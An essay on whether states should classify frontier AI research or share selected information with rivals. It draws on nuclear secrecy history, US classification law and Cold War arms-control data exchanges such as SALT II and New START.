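# Secrecy and transparency in frontier AI research: classification versus international confidence-building

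## Classification, confidence-building measures and the kinds of AI information at stake

Frontier AI research is the development of frontier models, which are artificial intelligence models at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most of this research. Governments now treat it as a national security matter and receive conflicting advice about it. Strategists who see a race to win recommend classifying the research and restricting publication. Those who hope for coordination between rival states want each side to share some information with the other about what it is building.

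A government can find both pieces of advice appealing at once. For example, a state's leading company might find a training method that reaches a given capability with half the usual computing power. The government would want to stop its rival from copying the method, which would erase the lead, but it would also want to avoid frightening the rival. If the government says nothing, foreign intelligence officers who see new data centres going up and well-known researchers no longer publishing may conclude that a weapons programme is under way, and the rival may rush a poorly tested system of its own into service. Publishing everything would calm that fear but give away the method. The government could instead choose selective disclosure, which means revealing some kinds of information, or revealing it only to some parties, while protecting the rest. It might announce the size of the latest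 training run (the computation that produces or substantially improves a model) and what the model could do in tests, but keep the training method secret. This would reassure the rival only if the rival believed the announcement.

### Classification and other kinds of secrecy

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to cleared people, with penalties for disclosure. American classification rests largely on a series of presidential orders, which Kosar's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (2009) traces back to one that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials grade information by the harm they expect its release to cause, from "Confidential" through "Secret" to "Top Secret", which they reserve for exceptionally grave damage to national security. The federal government must own, produce or control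 the information, which must also concern a listed subject. The list in the preceding order, the White House's *Executive Order 12958*, included scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could cover much AI research. The condition about ownership and control is more restrictive, because the government cannot ordinarily use an executive order to classify a method that a private company developed with its own money.

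Two smaller provisions of the 2009 White House order bear on dealings with a rival. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so officials may have to keep protecting material that is already public. The order also presumes that unauthorized release of a foreign government's information damages national security. Data that a rival shares in confidence is therefore protected, so classification can help states exchange information as well as hinder them.

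Trade secrecy and export controls also keep AI research out of view. Under trade secrecy, a developer hides a training method for commercial reasons, decides which employees may see it, and can normally publish it without asking anyone. Export controls are laws governing transfers abroad. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes them as restrictions on sending goods, technologies and services to entities outside the country, some aimed at particular recipients and others at particular uses. The American munitions rules also cover information, so many AI companies test their models' knowledge of weapons only with material that the rules do not control.

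The last practice is voluntary restraint in publishing, where researchers hold work back. This was unusual in AI ten years ago. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recalls an open publishing culture in which Google engineers shared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Leading developers have since become far more guarded, mostly without government orders. This matters for diplomacy because a government can offer information it controls to a rival, but it cannot promise a company's trade secrets unless the company agrees or a law compels disclosure.

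### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step such as notification, data exchange or a hotline by which states reduce mistrust and misreading without necessarily limiting what they build. The idea took shape in the Cold War. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that after the Cuban Missile Crisis the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that war might come but wanted any war to be deliberate, not the result of an accident or misunderstanding. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed rules for naval encounters in 1972. The term entered diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states at Helsinki agreed to voluntary notice and observation of major military activities.

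In the CNAS account, states that sign an arms control agreement agree not to research, produce, field or use some weapon, while states that adopt a CBM may continue to build whatever they like. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) writes that CBMs for AI are voluntary, cannot replace treaties, and need not limit a country's development of the technology.

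In practice, the boundary between CBMs and arms control is blurred, because some CBMs impose limits, usually on behaviour. The Vienna Document of 1999, for instance, capped how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops a state could hold within three calendar years. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, observes that no definition of CBMs is universally accepted. Her typology counts arms control, data exchange and verification (ways for one party to check another's claim without having to trust it) as "capability-based" measures, and hotlines and regular dialogues as "behaviour-based" ones. For AI, the narrower usage that excludes arms control is more helpful, since the political attraction of a CBM is that a state can accept it without giving up the race.

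Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. Border agreements between China and India did not prevent their troops from clashing in 2020, though CNAS credits the agreements with keeping the death toll down, because both armies generally avoided firearms. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military declined a hotline call from the American defense secretary. According to Shoker and colleagues, one explanation researchers gave at the time was that Chinese officers saw this kind of transparency as a disadvantage because it makes brazen behaviour by the other side seem normal, in which case a better hotline would not have helped.

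### The 2023 workshop and the UNIDIR papers

The proceedings by Shoker and colleagues came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Their list of measures for AI has six entries:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents describing a model's intended uses, limits and test results
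- content provenance and watermarks, which mark material as AI-generated
- collaborative red teaming (joint attempts to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

The list rests on an argument that recurs throughout the debate on selective disclosure. Workshop participants held that research to make models safer is separate from research to make them more capable, so states can cooperate on the first while withholding the second. They pointed out that companies already behaved this way and gave away tools for evaluation and provenance. The argument has considerable merit, but the two kinds of research overlap. Training on human feedback made public models safer, according to the proceedings, but it also made them far more useful to ordinary customers. CNAS had raised the military version of this concern two years earlier, warning that if one state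 teaches another how to test AI properly, the other may end up with weapons that work better. Horowitz and Scharre suggested sharing an outline of the testing process while withholding the technical details. They acknowledged that a state would still have to decide whether it feared an enemy's reliable systems more than its accident-prone ones.

Several entries on the list were under way in 2023. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March, volunteers and non-profit groups kept open databases of AI incidents, and several companies submitted models to public red teaming at the DEF CON hacker conference in August. System cards have since become routine at the leading American developers, and government AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models, have run joint tests across borders. Measures that require two rival governments to cooperate have moved more slowly. Romansky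 records that talks between the United States and China in 2024 led to an agreement to emphasize human control over nuclear command, and Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents only in September 2026.

In May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from every UN regional group to score a list of possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. Puscas reports the results in a second *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7. Sharing best practices for testing scored 3.5, and a new UN expert group on the subject came last at 2.5. On legal reviews of AI weapons, the delegates were more willing to fund training for other countries' reviewers (3.3) than to publicize their own methods (3.0). The sample was small, and Puscas treats the results as only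 illustrative. None of the measures would have disclosed much, and none would have required a state to announce a training run or hand over the results of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous domains such as cyberattack or biology.

### Seven kinds of information

"AI research" is too broad a category for deciding what to keep secret. The table lists seven kinds of information and compares how much disclosing each would help a rival with how much reassurance it would provide.

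| Information | What a rival gains from it | What reassurance it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers learned in training | The finished capability. With enough hardware the rival can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards | Inspectors could test the model directly, but at the price of giving it away |
| Algorithms, including algorithmic secrets: unpublished methods that get more capability from the same computing power | A lasting improvement in every model it trains afterwards | Little. A method reveals how a developer builds models and hardly anything about their purpose |
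| Training data | A cheaper route to a similar model, and help in attacking the original | Some indication of purpose, though nobody can easily prove that a list of data is complete |
| Computing power and its use, with training runs measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) | An estimate of the other side's lead, and locations to spy on or sabotage | Considerable, for a state that fears a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement. Chips and power supplies are physical and countable |
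| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what is achievable and where the model is weak | The most direct answer to the question of what the model can do, if the rival believes it |
| Safety methods | More dependable systems, including military ones | Fewer accidents on both sides, and some evidence of care |
| Incidents | Knowledge of weak points, and material for propaganda | Help in telling an accident from an attack |

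The case for secrecy is strongest in the first two rows, where disclosure would help a rival most and reveal least about intentions. Even there, secrecy is incomplete if a company sells access to its model, because every answer discloses something. Through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a competitor can acquire part of the stronger model's capability without stealing its weights.

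Evaluation results are the hardest case. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both the short and the long term, but warned that openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. He was right to be tentative about capability, because a rival may relax if it sees a modest score but race harder if it sees a startling one. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought that accurate information generally favours stability, but gave the counterexample that sensors good enough to find every submarine would weaken the deterrent they carry.

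In *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) divided information about AI development into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. Most rows of the table are technical. Strategic information covers what a developer or state intends to do, and revealing it often has little downside. Shoker and colleagues suggest, for example, that a government could define which capabilities need special approval, or merely name the officials who give it. The weakness of strategic information is that plans change and anyone can lie about them, whereas a chip count is at least a matter of fact.

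Krakovna also argued that publishing papers is safer than publishing code, because readers have difficulty rebuilding a working system from a paper alone. That was a fair argument in 2016, but coding models can now do much of the rebuilding, so the difference in safety is probably smaller.

### Three audiences

The same fact has different effects depending on who receives it. When a developer reports a dangerous capability to its own government, officials can prepare for it and classify what they write about it, but a rival state learns nothing and feels no safer. Public disclosure reaches the rival, but it also reaches terrorists and commercial competitors, and nobody can take it back. Outside researchers may catch a false claim once it is public. However, Shoker and colleagues warn that system cards often describe a base model when the public can use only a modified version, and that a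 state might exaggerate or understate what its model can do.

Private disclosure to a rival government is the least familiar of these in AI. According to CNAS, private military talks let officials aim a message at one listener, answer questions, and feel less pressure to look strong in front of voters. But citizens and allies cannot judge the information shared in these talks because they have not seen it.

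### Four questions

Each case below raises four questions: what did the parties reveal or withhold, to whom, when, and how could anyone check it? In 2013, UN experts on outer space used a similar set of questions, which Puscas reproduces. For each measure, they asked who, what, why, when and how, both about carrying it out and about demonstrating that a state had done so.

Timing matters because notice before a training run gives a rival a chance to object, while a report afterwards does not. Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention shows why checking matters too. Its members are supposed to file yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but Puscas describes the filings as scant and inconsistent. Some states may declare no major change while their biotechnology industries advance quickly, and others send in wrong figures through haste or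 poor coordination between agencies. Even an honest mistake can lower trust, because a reader abroad who compares the declaration with public information sees only that the two do not match.

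## Nuclear secrecy after 1940 and whether its law could reach AI research

People who want to lock down AI laboratories often point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nuclear physics is the main precedent for a government restricting a whole field of science, although the secrecy began with the scientists. In 1935 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis for England, proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the idea alien and thought the chain reaction Szilard feared was unworkable. After German chemists split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Szilard, by then in New York, proposed secrecy again, this time to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist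 at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep splitting others.

By March 1939 the Columbia physicists had measured about two neutrons per split nucleus, enough to make a chain reaction barely possible, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published the news that fission releases neutrons and did not want to stop publishing. They feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the pact. Like Fermi, they also doubted that manuscripts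 passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The scheme failed, and more than a year passed before the physicists' self-censorship was fairly complete.

Secrecy then had one striking success. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and they kept the result to themselves. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes this account from an Oak Ridge history of classification, whose author thought the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American figure. Because the Germans happened to get this one measurement wrong, the episode is weak evidence of how long physicists could have hidden a result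 their rivals measured correctly.

Gregory Breit and John Tate, editors of the *Physical Review*, corresponded with Szilard, Fermi and others about voluntary limits on publishing, according to the Open Library record of their papers. The Californian group that discovered plutonium in December 1940 submitted letters to the journal, but readers did not see the details until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

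### The Manhattan Project and the Smyth Report

The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Science for the People, writes that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly" into government control of publication and then of nearly all atomic information. Manhattan Project officials relied on compartmentalization, a policy that Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* calls strict. People learned only what their own work required.

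*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on Wellerstein's later book, describes the project's security officers as using the compartments to keep out enemy and allied spies and to stop scientists, politicians and the public from seeing the whole project. They failed only against the allied spies. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, worried a great deal that Congress would discover the budget and cut it off. He later argued that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on disloyalty. Responsibility for catching spies was also split between the FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other.

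Within three days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, releasing it to everyone, including the Soviet Union, at the same time. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such weapons and that Soviet scientists would learn most of the contents anyway. They also expected reporters and tens of thousands of former employees to talk, and wanted to make clear which subjects were safe to discuss. Smyth barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium. On bomb design, he described only the "obvious method" of shooting one piece of fissile material into another. He left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core until a chain reaction begins.

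Officials argued for years over whether the Smyth report had given away too much. Groves thought the secrets most worth protecting were the advanced technical ones, which Smyth had left out. His critics thought a rival would save more time by learning the general outline of the American programme. The historian Michael Gordin judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet managers used the report as a general guide to separating uranium isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work. An AI developer that publishes a model's test scores but hides its training method relies on much the same reasoning as Groves. A competitor can conclude from the scores alone that an approach works and is worth funding.

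American outsiders could also fill in what Smyth had left out. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar during the war and never had access to bomb secrets. Starting from the Smyth Report and prewar papers, they worked out the idea of implosion within months and wrote it into a textbook. The government's declassification office was asked to review the manuscript but had no procedure for work from outside the project. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw that the reviewers could ask the scientists to drop every reference to assembling a bomb, but that any narrower request would reveal which passage was correct. He advised the War Department to make no comment. Groves insisted on deleting the section, and the scientists agreed, but he refused their request for a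 letter stating that they were under no suspicion.

### What the spies added

Soviet agents supplied much of what Smyth had withheld. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for separating uranium and plans for part of the Oak Ridge plant. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, but some held important positions. Two agents independently delivered the implosion design. The second report helped because Soviet managers expected to be executed if the first test failed, and they feared that a single report might be American disinformation. The Soviets copied the design for the bomb they exploded on August 29, 1949.

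The historian David Holloway, whose study of the Soviet programme the essay treats as the most thorough in English, estimates that without intelligence from abroad the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Gordin is less certain that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted everything they received, though he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. The essay cautiously sides with Holloway, while calling his figure a subjective guess, and argues persuasively that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Holloway also stresses that Soviet physicists could use the stolen material only because they were already so advanced. Secrecy could therefore have delayed such a capable rival by a few years, but not much more.

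A few years' difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb may have mattered a good deal. According to the essay, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion in 1948 but backed one in 1950, partly because he expected his new bomb to deter American intervention. Spying may also have damaged diplomacy. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a spy in the Anglo-Canadian branch of the work, may have made governments less likely to hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

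### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission control over "restricted data". Congress defined this as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the government had declassified. Wellerstein points out that the wording was unclear about whether "all data" included the ideas of private citizens. At the time, it was commonly read to include them. The penalties for mishandling restricted data included death. Navy officer William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, feared that the commissioners themselves might be liable if they allowed the Pennsylvania chapter on implosion to appear.

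An official must normally decide to classify information, but anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment somebody produces it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule applies equally to a weapons laboratory, a private company and an undergraduate. In 1976 a Princeton student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. A person commits a crime by communicating restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to prevent a disclosure.

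Congress rewrote the law in 1954 and, because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry, allowed companies to receive some restricted data. Unless the law authorized an exception, the new act barred exchanging the data with other countries until enforceable international safeguards existed. According to Mark and Scher, officials can also declassify restricted data for practical purposes, such as verifying arms-control treaties. A similar act for AI would need such a provision if lawmakers hoped to trade information with a rival later.

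### *The Progressive* and SILEX

The government's most serious attempt to enforce these rules against a publisher came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer without access to secrets, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and figured out how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his article. In *United States v. The Progressive*, the government conceded that the separate facts were public but argued that Morland had brought together concepts nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". The judge agreed, with some apprehension, and issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that revealed the material. No higher court ruled on whether born secrecy is constitutional, and the decision does not bind other courts.

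Morland had pieced together a secret that the government already had. A private AI method would be a new invention, so the better precedent is SILEX, a privately developed uranium enrichment process that the government classified. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, first called SILEX the only case of its kind, then corrected itself after hearing from current and former classification officials. One remembered a laser technique for separating isotopes, and the other remembered fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission also published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report any process as soon as it was shown to work.

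The government has classified private inventions, but only occasionally and in small industries where officials knew roughly who was doing what. The 1972 notice suggests that the numbers stayed small because officials must find out about information before they can guard it, even when the law makes it secret without any official's decision.

### Why ordinary classification falls short

Ordinary classification does not cover most company research because the government can classify only what it owns, produces or controls. This limit exists because ordinary classification rests on an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch. The order binds officials, along with contractors and others who accept a clearance, but it does not give the president control over a private company's research notes.

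The government could bring a method within these rules by paying for the research or taking over the project. It can also classify its own AI work, which makes the classified benchmarks of 2026 possible. The June 2026 executive order directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

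Some existing laws reach private research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists the legal precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets as an open question. MIRI's draft treaty from later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites two such precedents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can order that an invention with national security implications be kept secret, but only once someone applies for a patent, and a developer that relies on trade secrecy may never apply. Under the "deemed exports" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Neither law would restrict what an American company tells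 its American employees, or make a method secret as soon as someone thought of it.

### A new statute and the First Amendment

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. Courts now require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of major political or economic importance, and since 2024 they have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws they administer. The new law would therefore have to state plainly that an agency may classify privately funded AI research. Mark and Scher consider the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used as authority for its AI order, a poor substitute. A president might use it to collect information from computing providers, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence, not to keep research secret.

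The new law would also need a workable definition of dangerous research. This is harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, which were a fairly stable subject, because an AI technique that looks exotic one year may be taught to students the next. Agencies normally revise their rules slowly. White House officials can spend up to 90 days reviewing a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Some military and foreign-affairs rules are exempt from public comment, and Congress could grant further exemptions. But the faster an agency can change what counts as a crime, the harder it is for researchers to know whether they are breaking the law.

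The constitutional problem is harder to solve by rewriting the law. A government order forbidding publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study, because the government had not met its burden of justifying the restraint. Under the standard that Mark and Scher draw from the case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in *The Progressive* thought that publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb met this test. Mark and Scher doubted in September 2025 that officials could offer comparable evidence about AI research, since nobody had yet demonstrated destruction on that scale. A court would consider what had happened by the time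 it heard the case, but the government would still have to show that publishing the particular paper would cause such damage.

Legal protection may also depend on the kind of AI information. In the 1990s, a researcher who had written an encryption program challenged the export rules that stopped him from publishing it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a district court treated his source code as speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished it from object code, which instructs a machine and communicates nothing to a reader. The decisions do not bind courts considering AI, but Mark and Scher infer from them that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and probably does not protect model weights, which no human can read. This is a problem for advocates of secrecy because the government would have more trouble justifying a ban on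 sharing algorithms, which are harder to guard because they spread by word of mouth, than on sharing weights, which a company can lock up as a file.

Mark and Scher expect a licence for releasing models to survive a constitutional challenge more easily than a ban on publishing research, provided that the agency sets clear standards, decides promptly and allows appeal to a court. Their caution deserves weight because they think classification would be sound policy, and Scher works at MIRI. Leading companies may never bring such a challenge, since they already hide their best methods and might welcome a law that punished departing employees for taking them. University researchers and developers who give their models away are more likely to sue.

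### Whether model outputs are already restricted data

Laws Congress has already passed may cover AI models' output about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that produces instructions for building an atomic bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if all the information came from public sources, because the government won the *Progressive* case on that theory. They think the chance of liability is high, and note that the authorities could subpoena a developer to examine its model.

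How secrecy law applies to a model may depend on whether its weights are published. A company that keeps the weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an unfiltered answer would be secret. If a developer publishes weights from which users can extract weapon designs, the weights themselves might be restricted data, and nobody could recall the copies.

The argument is plausible but rests on a preliminary injunction that no appeals court reviewed. The criminal provision also requires intent to injure the country or reason to believe that the data will do so, and a developer could answer that it neither wrote nor knew of a particular output. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in 1979 seemed to infer the necessary belief from the danger of the material, and that developers weaken their defence when they publicly warn of nuclear risks from their models. They ask the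 government to say in advance which capabilities would violate the act. Even if they are right, the act covers only nuclear information, so it would not apply to a method for training a better general model, however dangerous the model.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The case for copying nuclear secrecy begins with the value of what a rival could steal. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor cut off from two years of progress would need about eight times as much computing power to match the leader, assuming it discovered nothing for itself. The real advantage would be smaller, because Chinese AI researchers make their own discoveries,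 as Soviet physicists did, but a leader might still value it.

Supporters can also argue that secrecy does not have to be perfect to be useful. Mark and Scher observe that only nine states are known to have nuclear weapons and no non-state group is publicly known to have them, though they concede that secrecy's contribution may be indirect. MIRI's draft treaty similarly argues that a clear ban on dangerous research would deter many researchers even without monitoring every workplace, because most want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

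The comparison between nuclear and AI secrecy is weakest on fissile material. Someone who knew how to build a bomb in 1945 still needed uranium or plutonium, and a vast industrial plant to produce it. Nunn May gave the Soviet Union 162 micrograms of uranium-235, far too little for a weapon. An AI researcher can memorize a complete method and leave the building with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that valuable insights are often compact and can leak through an ordinary conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The people they consulted rated human intelligence operations as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

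Advanced chips partly restore the analogy, because someone who remembers an algorithm still needs an enormous supply of them to train a frontier model. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, stolen ideas will matter less and hardware more if the scaling hypothesis is right and developers can reach far more powerful AI largely by making existing kinds of model bigger. But the essay also gives a reason not to rely on hardware alone. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design helped Soviet engineers manage with the poor ore they had. A more efficient training method could similarly help a country short of chips. Mark and Scher add that better algorithms and cheaper hardware may eventually allow dangerous work outside large data centres, where officials would struggle to detect it.

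Frontier AI also developed in commercial companies that compete for customers and staff, while the Manhattan Project was a wartime state programme whose workers Groves could sort into compartments. Compartmentalization is the central recommendation of the RAND study too, which sets out five ascending levels of protection. Companies could adopt the first two as ordinary good practice, and probably the third without fundamental changes. The top two involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help to arrange some of these. The measures would slow research, and employees who disliked them could leave for a competitor unless every company had the same rules.

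Vetting has its own risks. The United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. AI companies also depend on foreign talent, and the espionage essay warns that excluding people for their origins could be unjust and self-defeating. It also warns that secrecy could keep outside researchers from noticing when a model is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Looking back on the nuclear system, Wellerstein writes that such controls "don't go away fast", so restrictions on AI research may be difficult to remove later.

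## What arms-control treaties disclosed and what they withheld

The United States and the Soviet Union began telling each other how many missiles they had, where they kept them and when they planned to test them while it was still a crime under American law to disclose nuclear secrets. Eventually they let each other's officers inspect their bases. Neither side revealed its warhead designs. These exchanges are the main precedent for rivals sharing data about AI.

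### The hotline, SALT II and launch notices

The hotline of 1963 was a teleprinter link that let either leader send an explanation in a crisis, but gave the recipient no way to check whether it was true. It carried no routine information about weapons. Each government enciphered its messages with tapes of random characters that its embassy delivered to the other side. The machines were commercial models, so neither government had to show the other its own cipher equipment.

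The first large exchange of figures came with SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Negotiators in the previous round of talks had worked largely from American estimates of Soviet forces, but this time each side listed its own. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The United States declared 1,054, 656 and 573. American satellites had already counted most of the Soviet launchers, so Moscow revealed little by confirming the numbers. The exchange gave both governments an agreed baseline for settling later disputes about whether forces had changed. The list omitted the accuracy of the missiles, the power of their warheads and their targets.

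A May 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload should land, but not the purpose of the test. The other side would probably detect the launch by satellite or radar anyway, so it would soon discover a false notice. An accurate notice helps officers avoid mistaking a test for an attack.

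### Inspections under the INF Treaty and START

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but had trouble with smaller ones that both sides carried on trucks and could move at night. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned these missiles, so it needed inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the negotiators nearly failed to agree on what the inspectors could see. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

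In the second round the Americans asked for access to only one missile production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments accepted the risk that some violations might escape notice. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

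START, a treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, combined inspections with a much larger exchange of data. Under the treaty, each government gave its rival information that it withheld from its own citizens. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* (2011), the governments classified the detailed data they exchanged between 1994 and 2009 but published aggregate numbers twice a year.

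### New START's numbers and its secrets

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported the first figures as 1,800 American warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,537 Russian warheads on 521. By early 2022, the United States had 1,515 warheads on 686 missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,474 on 526, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*.

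Four kinds of disclosure supported those totals. The governments kept a shared database of their forces and updated it every six months (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Between updates they sent notifications, for example when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Each side could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides could also exchange telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight, for up to five launches a year. START had required telemetry from nearly every test, so New START revealed less about missile tests.

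The inspections were useful because the database made specific claims. For the first time, the two sides exchanged the actual number of warheads on individual missiles, and inspectors could pick a missile at random and count its warheads, an American official told a conference covered by the Arms Control Association. If the count differed from the declaration, the host had to explain why. Satellites were a further check. During the first year, the United States also showed Russian officers its B-2 stealth bomber and, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, held a one-time exhibition to show that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* lists 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications in the first decade.

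The treaty let both sides keep much secret. Hosts could cover the warheads during an inspection, so inspectors counted objects without seeing their shape. Neither side had to reveal how its warheads worked, how powerful they were, where it had aimed them or where its submarines were patrolling. The treaty did not count warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, and it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The published totals were therefore reliable for what the treaty counted, but neither side could use them to learn the size of the other's whole stockpile.

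Even a good inspection system left disputes. Russia complained that it could not verify that converted U.S. launchers could not be returned to nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* notes that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

### Suspension and expiry

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Notifications continued through Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and had reached 23,609 by April 7 that year. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Russia then failed to deliver the data due in March, Inside Defense reported. In June the United States stopped telling Russia where its missiles and launchers were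 and withheld telemetry. It kept notifying Russia of missile launches, an exchange that helped both sides avoid a mistaken nuclear alert but revealed little about either side's forces.

New START expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. By August there was no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

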